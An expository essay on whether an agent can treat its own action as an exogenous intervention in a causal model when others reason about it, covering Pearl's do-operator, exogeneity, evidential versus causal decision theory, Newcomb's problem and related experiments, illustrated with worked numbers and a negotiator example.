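# Treating one's own action as an exogenous variable when other agents reason about it

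## What it means to treat an action as exogenous

A causal model describes mathematically what causes what, and one of its main uses is to predict the likely results of an action before anyone takes it. The standard method treats the action as exogenous, meaning that its value is set outside the model and the model is used only to work out what follows from it. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists all use this method, and it works for many purposes. It causes problems when the model contains other agents who reason about the action. They may predict it, guess at the reasons for it, or reach their own decisions by the same method.

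Suppose a negotiator is considering delaying a reply for a week. Some effects of the delay are easy to trace. The other side will have less time before their own deadline, and a rival bidder may lose interest. But the other side will also ask why the reply is late. They may conclude that she has a better offer or cannot get her board's approval, and they will respond to that conclusion as well as to the lost week. They may even have expected the delay and allowed for it in their last offer, in which case something she would like to count as an effect of the delay was in place before she decided. Whether she can still treat the delay as a value she sets from outside depends on what "from outside" means, and the literature contains more than one meaning.

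### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model contains exogenous variables, which get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables, which get their values from other variables in the model. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives computer scientist Judea Pearl's formal definition, which has four parts: a set U of exogenous variables, a set V of endogenous variables, a set F of equations, and a probability distribution P(U) over U. Modellers often assume that the exogenous variables are independent of one another, but the definition does not require it. Each endogenous variable has one equation, which states how its direct causes and background factors determine its value. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph.

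An intervention, which Pearl writes do(A=a), replaces the equation for a variable with a constant and leaves the other equations as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) and *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on updating causal models, both define it this way. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob at 3 (high), the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. If someone forces the flame to 1 by other means, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The gas level stays at 3, because the flame doesn't affect it, and the meat comes out rare.

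Intervening differs from observing when two variables share a cause. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency (K) but can't tell when she has it. The deficiency makes her more likely to eat a banana (B) on the way to work and more likely to get a migraine (M). Bananas have no effect on migraines. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1.

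Suppose an onlooker sees her eat a banana. Days with both a deficiency and a banana make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the total, and days with a banana but no deficiency make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So 0.18 out of 0.26 banana days, or about 69%, are deficiency days, and

P(M=1 | B=1) ≈ 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65.

On days without a banana the figure is about 0.12. If instead someone sets B by an intervention, the arrow from K to B disappears, the chance of a deficiency stays at 20%, and

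P(M=1 | do(B=1)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

which is also the value of P(M=1 | do(B=0)). The whole gap between 0.65 and 0.12 comes from the common cause.

Late replies may be related to failed deals as bananas are to migraines. A firm in financial trouble tends to answer late and to back out of deals, so a record in which late replies precede failed deals is little evidence of what a late reply would do. The cases differ in that a migraine does not depend on what anyone infers from the banana, whereas the negotiator's counterpart sees the delay, can infer financial trouble from it as the onlooker does, and can act on that inference (economists study such inferences under the name of signalling). The negotiator's intervention removes the arrow from trouble to delay in her own model, but the counterpart may not know that she has intervened.

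### Three meanings of "exogenous"

Engle, Hendry and Richard complained in *Exogeneity* that nobody seemed to have defined the term unambiguously. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, found at least three meanings among economists and proposed his own definition. Modelling one's own action requires distinguishing three properties a variable can have: it has no causes inside the model, it is statistically independent of the outcome's other causes, and its relationship to the outcome stays the same when the way its value is set changes.

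Whether a variable has causes inside a model depends on what the model includes. The grill's knob is exogenous because the model has no equation for it, but a bigger model that included a cook could have one. Leamer gives the example of price, which an economist may properly treat as exogenous in a theory of how much firms supply, as long as the theory leaves out the buyers. An intervention do(A=a) always makes A exogenous in this sense, because it deletes the only equation that gave A causes.

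Independence is a stronger requirement than coming from outside the model. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) requires both, asking that exogenous variables also be mutually independent, or at least uncorrelated. *Choosing Exogeneity Assumptions in Potential Outcome Models* (2022) describes exogeneity in general as an assumption about the dependence between something the analyst observes and something unobserved. The assumption ranges in strength from zero correlation to full statistical independence. A variable can easily come from outside the model without being independent. If potassium is left out of Cheryl's model, bananas no longer have a cause in the model, but they are still correlated with the unlisted cause of her migraines.

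Independence also means little until someone specifies which effect is at issue. Leamer borrows a simple piece of algebra to show this. Suppose y = b·x + Z, where Z stands for everything else that affects y and averages zero whatever the value of x. The same equation can be written as y = (b+1)·x + W, where W = Z − x, so the leftover term W does vary with x. This makes x exogenous with respect to the coefficient b but not with respect to b+1. Choosing which coefficient to care about takes more than the data. It requires a thought experiment in which x changes and the rest of the mechanism stays the same.

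This is why Leamer preferred to define exogeneity as invariance. On his definition, x is exogenous for y if the distribution of y given x stays the same under a specified family of changes to the process that generates x. Engle and his co-authors call a closely related property super exogeneity. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, state its central condition, which is that the parameters describing how y responds to x must not change when the parameters of the process generating x change. They add that no relationship is invariant to every possible change, so a claim of invariance always needs a stated class of changes.

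Invariance is the meaning that other agents threaten most directly, because people respond to what they expect. The best-known argument to this effect is the economist Robert Lucas's critique of 1976, which warned that relationships estimated under one policy may shift when the policy does. Hendry and Santos give a formula for the problem that fits the negotiator quite well. Let z be the length of a delay in days, m the length the other side expects, and y the discount, in thousands of dollars, that they build into their offer. Leaving out constants and past values, the average discount for a given delay is

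E(y | z) = (β − γ)·m + γ·z,

where β measures the response to expected delay and γ the response to actual delay once expectations are fixed. Suppose β = 2 and γ = 0.5, and suppose the negotiator's firm has usually taken about four days. Her records will then show a line of 6 + 0.5z. Reading along it, she would predict that going from four days to eight raises the discount from 8 to 10. If eight days becomes the firm's habit and the other side comes to expect it, m rises to 8, the line itself moves up to 12 + 0.5z, and the discount is 16. For one eight-day delay produced by a shock that the other side cannot see (the ideal experiment in a strategic setting), the old line would still be the right guide, provided her earlier delays varied for reasons just as hidden.

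Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, thinks that econometricians overcomplicated exogeneity. In his reading, super exogeneity means that P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), which holds when x is independent of all the error terms that affect y. He therefore reduces invariance to independence. He fairly objects that the older definition depends on notation, which a causal property cannot do, because the notation determines whether the parameters of one distribution "appear" in another. If we describe two yes-or-no variables by the probabilities of their four combinations, every parameter of P(y | x) also appears in P(x), but none does if we describe them by P(x) and the two conditional probabilities.

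But his equation can fit the negotiator's records and still mislead her if the firm's habit changes. While the habit stays at four days and the delays vary around it at random, observing a delay and imposing one give the same prediction. Pearl's framework can handle a change in the habit, but only if the modeller adds the habit as a further variable, with one arrow to the delay and another to the other side's expectations.

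### Two formulas for the value of an action

Decision theory uses these probabilities to recommend actions. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities must depend on the action in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing.

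Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action on whose performance, taken as news, the agent expects the best outcome. With s ranging over the possible states of the world, it uses the ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × utility(a, s).

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action with the best expected causal consequences. In the language of interventions it becomes

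CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × utility(a, s).

CDT is older than this notation. In 1972, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that s would obtain if the agent did a, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does. These versions agree in ordinary cases. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour later interpreted CDT in terms of interventions, and Hitchcock extended that interpretation in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

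The two formulas lead Cheryl to opposite choices. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. By EDT, eating the banana is worth 1 − 20 × 0.65, or about −12, and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. By CDT, eating is worth −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat it. Most people find CDT's answer sensible, since abstaining would avoid evidence of a deficiency without changing whether she has one. But if Cheryl is sure that her choice is an intervention, the two formulas give her the same result, so the example is less decisive against EDT than it looks. Whether deliberating agents may think of their choices in that way is disputed, and Schwarz is among those who object.

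### Newcomb's problem

The two theories disagree most sharply when a predictor replaces the potassium. Robert Nozick published this case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

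| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility be money. Taking the choice as news about the forecast, EDT gives

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

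CDT treats the forecast as a past event that no present choice can affect. If p is the agent's probability that the million is in the box, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for any value of p.

EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Some philosophers hold that the agent should take one box if the predictor is perfect, because the only real options are then a million and a thousand. Howard Sobel replied that certainty makes no difference, because the agent who takes one box would still have done better by taking both.

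The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Defenders of CDT agree that they do, but deny that this makes the choice rational, saying that the problem rewards irrational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a more conciliatory answer. A rational person who could prepare for the problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor responds to dispositions, but once the boxes are on the table, taking both is still the rational act. This seems right as a description of what CDT implies. Defenders who give this answer concede that the advice for choosing a decision rule (a mapping from what an agent observes to what the agent does) can differ from the advice for choosing an action under it. The answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks a good theory should recommend acting on the rule it recommends adopting.

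The usual version of Newcomb's problem has the same causal graph as Cheryl's case. Something about the agent causes both the choice and the forecast, and no arrow runs from the choice to the money in the opaque box. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on these causal facts. But the common cause in Cheryl's case was a mineral deficiency, which she could regard as separate from her deliberation, while in Newcomb's problem it is the agent's own way of making decisions. Deleting the arrow into the choice therefore means supposing that the choice comes from something other than the way the agent makes decisions.

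### Games and what an equilibrium holds fixed

In game theory, a game specifies the players, what each can do, what each knows when moving, and what each receives for every combination of choices. A strategy specifies a player's action in every situation the player might face. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In *Causality and Game Theory*, Smithline (2025) writes this condition as u(σ*, τ*) ≥ u(σ, τ*) for every alternative σ, where u is the player's payoff, σ* is the player's own strategy, and τ*, which is the same on both sides, stands for everyone else's strategies.

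The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how close this test is to CDT. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) gives a version in which both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the lone cooperator gets −3. If the other player's choice is held fixed, defecting is better by 1 in either case, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the players are instead psychological twins who match each other's choices 99% of the time, then under EDT cooperating is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−3) = −1.02 and defecting is worth −1.98. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, pointed out that each twin faces a Newcomb problem in which the other twin's choice plays the role of the opaque box.

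The equilibrium test keeps the other agents' strategies fixed but lets their actions change. Suppose the other side in the negotiation plans to improve the offer after a prompt reply and withdraw it after a late one. If the negotiator replies late instead of promptly, they withdraw the offer instead of improving it, but their plan stays the same because it already includes how they interpret a late reply. The test leaves out any revision of the plan, as would happen if they learned that she had begun to delay for tactical reasons. Smithline remarks that the relevant counterfactual in a strategic setting seldom holds everything else fixed, since other agents may adjust. The negotiator therefore has to decide how much of the other side's adjustment to count as a consequence of one late reply, and how much to attribute to a change in the way she replies.

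## Deciding whether a choice counts as an intervention

The negotiator has to know whether her decision to delay is an intervention before she can decide how much of the other side's reaction to count as an effect of her late reply. CDT evaluates an action as an intervention, which cuts the action off from its usual causes. But her decision has causes, such as her firm's finances and her habits, and the other side may know a good deal about them. Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberate choice meets the technical definition of an intervention, and about what an agent should do if it does not.

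### One formula and two views of choice

Meek and Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT is misplaced. They suggested that both theories can use EDT's formula and differ only in what they put in for the action. A defender of EDT conditions on the event that the agent takes one box, while a defender of CDT conditions on an intervention that makes the agent do so. On this view, the two sides can agree about what rationality requires, and they disagree about what happens when somebody decides.

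The argument depends on the causal Markov condition, an assumption that connects causal graphs with probabilities. It states that once the direct causes of a variable are given, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. It follows that two variables can correlate only if one affects the other, if they share a cause, or if someone has conditioned on an effect they have in common. Now add to the graph of Newcomb's problem a variable I that can set the agent's choice, has no causes in the graph and affects nothing except through the choice. I has no effect on the forecast and shares no cause with it, so the two are independent, even though the choice itself correlates strongly with the forecast. If p is the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box, then

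P(million | takes one box) = 0.99,

P(million | intervenes to take one box) = P(million | intervenes to take both) = p.

Conditioning on the intervention therefore favours taking both boxes by $1,000, as CDT does.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, builds this reading into the description of the options by writing each one as do(X=x) from the start. His examples include painting a wall red and raising taxes. Hitchcock defended Meek and Glymour's proposal at more length. He thinks causal models are useful in decision theory because an agent who uses them must state her causal assumptions and which question she is asking. He considered only agents who are certain which causal model is correct.

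The proposal also gives defenders of CDT more to say about Newcomb's problem than that it rewards irrational people. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), finds that reply insufficient because it seems a truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. If options are interventions, the truism and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since an agent expects to be richer by intervening to take both than by intervening to take one.

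An agent facing Newcomb's predictor has little reason to think she is intervening. The predictor has been right about nearly everyone, and presumably most of those people also felt that the choice was up to them. According to Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, an interventionist can reply that a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the model do not cause it, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should admit that she is probably not intervening but choose as if she were, because if she is not intervening, those norms do not apply.

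This is consistent, but it requires the agent to ignore the situation she believes she is in. Suppose instead that she gives probability q to her choice being an intervention, whichever option she takes, and weights the two cases accordingly. If she is not intervening, taking one box is better by $979,000, the gap between EDT's two figures. If she is intervening, taking both is better by $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better overall unless q is above 979/980, or about 99.9%. Which option is better therefore depends almost entirely on whether she may ignore the more likely case. Stern himself has developed a Generalized Interventionist Decision Theory, in which he gives up EDT's formula, to also cover agents who should see themselves as not intervening and agents who are unsure. He argued that the most natural way of extending Meek and Glymour's proposal to these agents fails.

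An older defence of EDT reaches CDT's answers without mentioning interventions. Ellery Eells and Huw Price argued in the 1980s that agents usually have evidence about their own inclinations, and that this evidence removes the misleading correlation. If Cheryl's potassium deficiency leads her to eat bananas only by giving her a craving, and she notices the craving, then eating the banana gives her no further evidence about the deficiency, so EDT permits her to eat it. The defence works when the common cause operates through something the agent can notice. As Stern points out, it fails if the predictor forecasts both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow it, because her final choice is then still evidence about the forecast.

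### Choices without interventions and interventions without choices

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that the event Meek and Glymour want to condition on may not exist. He argues that a predictor can err either because the agent's disposition leaves her choice partly open, or because the disposition fully determines the choice but the predictor has imperfect evidence about it. In the second case, nothing except the disposition influences the choice, so no independent factor could serve as I.

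Schwarz thinks the reply that such an agent does not really choose sets too high a standard for choice. Hardly anyone believes that robots are free from causal determination, yet they face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots.

A defender of CDT has a better answer, though Meek and Glymour cannot use it. In a structural causal model, do(A=a) means replacing the equation for A, and a modeller can do that even if nothing in the world could have broken the equation. So P(s | do(a)) can be calculated even for an agent whose disposition determines what she does. But it is then no longer the probability of s given some event that might occur. Stern makes this point in arguing against the use of Pearl's operator to rescue the shared formula. He says that the expression is not a true conditional probability, despite the notation. This answer therefore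 saves CDT from Schwarz's objection, but its defender must give up the claim that CDT and EDT differ only about which event occurs.

In Schwarz's next case, the intervention is not the agent's doing. Her disposition normally settles what she does, but random electrical fluctuations in her muscles occasionally make her hand take one box regardless. The fluctuations are independent of her disposition and affect which boxes she gets only by moving her hand, so they satisfy the technical definition of an intervention. But they do not respond to her beliefs or desires, and she has no control over them. If we evaluate taking one box by conditioning on a fluctuation, we calculate how much money she should expect if her arm twitched.

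The negotiator's equivalent would be a fault in her mail server that delayed a reply by a week. The fault is a good intervention on the delay, and might even be the ideal experiment for measuring the effect of lateness, but it is not a decision. The technical definition of an intervention depends on where a cause sits in the graph, not on whether the agent is the one acting. It therefore cannot show that her decisions are interventions, however free they feel.

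### When the agent is unsure of the chances

Versions of the theory that use conditional probabilities face a further problem, even if the agent is certain that her choice is an intervention. Stern raised this objection in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), and Schwarz works through it with numbers.

Let I=1 mean that the agent intervenes to perform some action and I=0 that she intervenes to refrain. Let O=1 be a good outcome that the action does not affect. She knows this causal structure but not the chances, and she gives probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses:

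| | Chance of I=1 | Chance of O=1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under each hypothesis I and O are independent, as the causal Markov condition requires. Before she acts, her probability for O=1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But I=1 is much likelier under H1, so learning that she has intervened is evidence for H1. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H1 | I=1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9,

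and therefore

P(O=1 | I=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The same steps give P(O=1 | I=0) = 0.18. If the outcome is worth 100 and the action costs 10, acting appears to be worth 82 − 10 = 72 and refraining 18, so she would pay 10 for an action that has no effect on the outcome.

Her probabilities contain no mistake. Stern shows this with a case about weather forecasters. Rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai have no causal connection. One forecaster puts the chance of each at 0.8 and another puts the chance of each at 0.4. One of them is right, and you have no idea which, so your probability for bad air should be 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the forecaster who said 0.8 becomes twice as likely to be right as the other, and your probability for bad air in Shanghai should rise to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. The gap in Meek and Glymour's argument is that the causal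 Markov condition constrains the objective chances but not the beliefs of someone who is unsure what those chances are.

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already proposed a way of calculating expected utility that avoids the problem. The agent lists the dependency hypotheses, which are the possible accounts of how the things she cares about depend on her present actions. She works out the value of each action under each hypothesis, and then averages using her current probabilities for the hypotheses:

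U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a, K), summing over the hypotheses K.

The weights P(K) are the same for every action, so any evidence the action would give about which K is true does not affect the calculation. In the example, acting is worth 90 − 10 = 80 under H1 and 10 − 10 = 0 under H2, an average of 40. Refraining is worth 90 under H1 and 10 under H2, an average of 50, so she should refrain, which is plainly correct.

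Stern adopted this method in 2017, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses and do(A=a) in place of a. One of his reasons was that a causal model can leave out most of the world, as long as it includes the common causes of the variables it contains. Lewis's hypotheses were maximally specific, and James Joyce had complained that people making real decisions cannot hold anything so detailed in mind.

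More recently Stern has looked for a way to keep the shared formula after all. Suppose that every hypothesis the agent takes seriously gives her choice the same chance, c. Observing the choice then cannot favour one hypothesis over another. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives outcome Y the chance Pᵢ(Y), then her probability for the choice X, given Y, is

P(X | Y) = Σ wᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y) / Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(Y) = c,

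and X and Y stay independent in her beliefs. Had both H1 and H2 given I=1 a chance of 0.5, the misleading 0.82 would have been 0.5. Stern calls the required assumption chance transparency: an agent making a genuine choice is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. He supports it with the idea that people know their own intentions without having to observe themselves. That seems a better argument for knowing what one intends than for knowing the odds that one will end up intending it. The negotiator could easily be unsure whether she is the kind of person who stalls, and find out partly by watching what she does.

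### Whether interventions are then redundant

Averaging over dependency hypotheses corrects for what the choice reveals about the chances. Stern's version also replaces the ordinary action with an intervention, and Schwarz asks why a theory would need both. In Newcomb's problem, the averaging appears to be enough by itself. Suppose the opaque box is empty under one hypothesis and contains the million under the other. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under either hypothesis, so it has the higher average value whatever the weights. This calculation uses only the ordinary action, not an intervention, so the worries about determined agents and twitching muscles don't arise. Schwarz concludes that interventions are redundant in decision theory.

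Schwarz soon had second thoughts, and reports in *IDT again* that Stern persuaded him in conversation that ordinary causal models cannot easily play this role. If a model assigns probability 1 to the opaque box being empty, then the box is empty whatever the predictor forecast, and the arrow from the forecast to the box is redundant. Causal modellers generally accept a minimality condition, which forbids arrows that could be removed without violating the causal Markov condition. But removing this arrow leaves a graph that no longer describes Newcomb's problem.

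The natural alternative is a single causal model that includes the predictor's known accuracy, which leaves no other hypotheses to average over. Conditioning on the ordinary action in this model gives EDT's answer, and only an intervention can give a different one. But Schwarz still doubts that the agent's decision is an intervention, because the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. He ended up more sceptical than before about using causal models in decision theory at all.

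So the redundancy claim holds only for dependency hypotheses detailed enough to state what is in the box. Interventions are still needed for hypotheses that describe only the general causal set-up, which are the kind people can usually write down and estimate from data. The negotiator could in principle list every state of mind the other side might already be in and evaluate a delay under each. But if she only has a model of how firms like hers come to reply late and how counterparts respond, she has to decide whether to cut the arrow into her own action.

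Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, tries to close the distance between the two from the other direction. He shows that in a structural causal model without cycles, the result of an intervention can be calculated as

P(s | do(a)) = Σ P(s | a, u) × P(u),

where u ranges over the possible settings of all the exogenous variables. Each u works much like one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. On Huber's interpretation, an agent who intervenes is conditioning on her total evidence, which includes the fact that she has made the action happen as well as the fact that it happened. One version of CDT then becomes a species of EDT. He adds that his formula gives the same advice however the agent divides up the possible states of the world, whereas Stern's does not.

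The term P(s | a, u) can be undefined. In a structural causal model, the exogenous variables determine everything else, including the action. If u contains a disposition to take both boxes, the probability of taking one box given u is zero, so the probability conditional on both is undefined. Huber notes that such gaps occur and says that one can fill them by consulting the causal model. But this means finding the outcome when the action has a value that its own equation would not have given it, which is again an intervention. Tung-Ying Wu's structural decision theory also uses structural causal models, and aims to cover decision problems for which the usual analysis of interventions is poorly suited.

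### Agents who know something about the future

In Meek and Glymour's argument, two variables can correlate if someone has conditioned on their common effect. Agents seldom know the effects of a choice before making it, but philosophers have invented many cases in which they do. Hitchcock extended the interventionist analysis to crystal balls and to time travellers, such as one who hopes to stop the library of Alexandria from burning but already knows that it burned.

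Stern describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. The woman doesn't smoke and would dislike it. Under CDT, she should not start, because her choice has no effect on the baby's genes. But given the low birth weight, smoking would make the genetic condition less likely by providing a less dangerous explanation.

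Suppose, for illustration, that the condition has a probability of 0.1, and that the chance of low weight is 0.9 with the condition, 0.5 with smoking alone and 0.05 with neither. Given low weight, the probability of the condition is 0.09/0.54, or about 0.17, if she intervenes to smoke, and 0.09/0.135, or about 0.67, if she intervenes not to. An agent who conditions on interventions would therefore take up smoking because doing so lowers the probability she assigns to the condition.

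Stern's remedy is to treat the low weight as imposed by an outside cause. The weight then carries no information about the genes, and the condition keeps its probability of 0.1 whatever she does. To justify this, he considers a stricter requirement, chance indifference, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. If each option had a chance of 0.5 before the oracle spoke, then with the figures above, conditioning on the low weight itself would raise the chance of her smoking to 0.8, and the choice would no longer be genuine. Treating the weight as imposed keeps the chances equal.

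Chance indifference is hard to believe of ordinary people. A negotiator who has replied late in nine of her last ten deals would hardly say that she is equally likely to reply late or on time in the next one, and a counterpart who has studied her record certainly would not. Stern accepts that the requirement may be too demanding. If it is, he writes in his 2026 summary, the interventionist approach may contain the beginnings of an argument against CDT. This seems a fair assessment of Meek and Glymour's proposal, which can deliver CDT's recommendations in every case if one accepts that habits and character do not affect the odds of a person's choices.

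### Whether a deliberating agent can predict herself

In all of these arguments, the agent can assign probabilities to her own choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, denied that she can do so while still making up her mind.

One argument for the thesis starts from a common way to measure how probable someone finds an event, which is to ask what odds she would accept on it. If the negotiator is offered a bet that pays $100 if she replies late, she can win it by replying late. The odds she accepts will therefore reflect what she is willing to do for $100, rather than what she believes she would have done anyway. Levi also argued from what counts as an option. If a rational agent is certain that she will choose rationally, and has worked out that only a prompt reply is rational, she must give a late reply probability zero. She can then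 no longer weigh up a late reply as a possibility, so there was nothing to deliberate about.

If Levi is right, an agent's own action is exogenous for her in the sense that her model contains neither an equation nor a probability for it. This is not enough for CDT, because statistical independence is a relation between variables that have probabilities, and an action without one is neither independent of the forecast nor correlated with it. Levi's thesis also applies only to the person deliberating. The other side can form a good estimate of how likely she is to delay, and can act on it, while she is still thinking.

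Critics of Levi reply that odds are only one way of measuring belief, and that a belief can exist even if measuring it disturbs it. People do seem to have beliefs about what they will choose. Someone wondering whether to go to the gym tonight may know that she probably won't. Joyce accepts that deliberating agents have such beliefs, but holds that they need not treat the evidence for them as binding, because the beliefs help to make themselves true. Yang Liu and Huw Price argued in 2020 that the disagreement is largely verbal, because Joyce's claim that an agent is free to disregard such evidence amounts to Levi's thesis. The choice of words still matters, because some methods require an agent to have probabilities for her own actions. These methods revise those probabilities to check whether an option still looks best once she expects to choose it.

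Price and Peter Menzies made the more radical proposal in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The relevant probabilities are those an agent would use if she regarded the action as starting with her, with no earlier history that could carry information. On this account, people have causal concepts because they are agents who see their own actions in this way, rather than first discovering which of their choices are interventions and then applying causal concepts to them. Price has since described CDT and EDT as objective and subjective sides of the same thing, related roughly as objective chance is to degree of belief.

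This would answer the worry about muscle twitches, since whether something is an intervention now depends on the agent's point of view rather than on a source of physical noise. But the account is less helpful when there is a good predictor, because an agent can regard her action as starting with her while the predictor is still right about it 99% of the time. Someone who follows Price must then either disregard the correlation while deliberating, or keep it and conclude that taking one box is in some sense a way of getting the million into the box. She cannot decide between these options from Menzies and Price's definition alone.

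### Assigning actions from outside

A more practical approach is to ask how anyone could measure the probabilities that CDT uses. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that EDT needs only observation. The agent watches others like herself face the same problem and records what they choose and how they fare. CDT needs the results of interventions, which in principle a randomised trial can supply. The experimenter finds sufficiently similar agents, assigns each an action at random, and records the outcomes. They add that the experimenter must assign the actions from outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen the assignment and adjusted the forecast to it.

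Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on this. Suppose half of the agents in a trial are disposed to take one box and half to take both, and the predictor reads dispositions with 99% accuracy. The experimenter tosses a coin for each agent after the predictor has filled the boxes. Dispositions are then balanced across the two groups, about half of each group finds the million, and the averages are

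assigned one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

assigned both boxes: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000.

If the predictor instead forecasts the assignments themselves, also with 99% accuracy, perhaps by seeing the list of coin tosses in advance, the averages become $990,000 and $11,000. Both trials randomise correctly, so the assigned action is independent of the agents' dispositions in each. Their results favour opposite choices because in the second trial the assignment influences the forecast. An experimenter who changed the agents' decision rules before the forecast, without assigning their actions, would measure a different effect from either trial.

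The condition is useful because it replaces a question about free will with one about information, namely whether anyone whose response matters could have known or guessed the assignment. For the negotiator, a coin tossed in private after the other side has fixed its offer meets the condition, but a policy of random delays that the other side has heard about does not. However, the condition only tells her when a trial measures the effect of an outside assignment, and she will be choosing for reasons, as an insider. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, treat the step from outside assignments to a decision maker's own choices as needing justification. They start with models that map actions to probabilities of outcomes, without further causal assumptions, and ask what would entitle a decision maker to identify her actions with interventions. They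 concentrate on symmetry assumptions.

### How people treat their own choices

In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), the psychologists Hagmayer and Sloman proposed that people decide by using a causal model of their situation, and that they represent their own choice as an intervention in it. In the first two experiments, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the last two, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions.

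In a test from the same research programme, the experimenter tells participants that A and a desirable outcome T tend to occur together. Some learn that A causes T, and others that a hidden factor causes both. *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) reports that Sloman and Hagmayer found in 2005 that people wanted to bring about A when it was a cause, and were comparatively indifferent when it was not. The correlation alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups were told about it.

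Nichols and Danks tested whether people can do this with causes they have learned from experience. They showed 48 students at Carnegie Mellon University a series of plants, some of which had received one or both of two fertilisers. Each student then chose a fertiliser and received $1 if it made a plant bloom. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 of the 48 chose it. When both worked but one was stronger, 39 chose the stronger. The students were worse at describing what they had learned. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave the fertiliser that had no effect an average rating of −23, as if it did harm.

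In another task, fertiliser raised soil nitrogen, which made roses bloom. Adding nitrogen directly had an 80% chance of success and paid $1, while adding fertiliser had a 60% chance and paid $3. Of the 16 students who read a description of these odds, 11 chose fertiliser, the option with the higher expected payment ($1.80 against $0.80).

These results show people using causal knowledge sensibly, but they don't distinguish CDT from EDT. The plants had received the fertilisers independently of each other, and no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the blooming. The chance of a bloom given a fertiliser was therefore the same whether one observed the fertiliser or applied it, so both theories recommend the same choice. The test with the hidden common cause does separate intervening from observing, but a participant who applies EDT's formula and takes her choice to be an intervention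 will still behave like a follower of CDT.

A larger or cleaner experiment of this kind also could not settle what people ought to do. It can show that people represent their choices as interventions, but whether that representation is accurate depends on their situation. It is probably harmless for a gardener choosing a fertiliser, because plants do not respond to predictions of the gardener's choice. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss cases in which people draw faulty causal inferences about their choices, such as self-deception. People who face a reliable predictor may be as confident as the gardener that their choice comes from outside the system, and the predictor's record is evidence that most of them are wrong.

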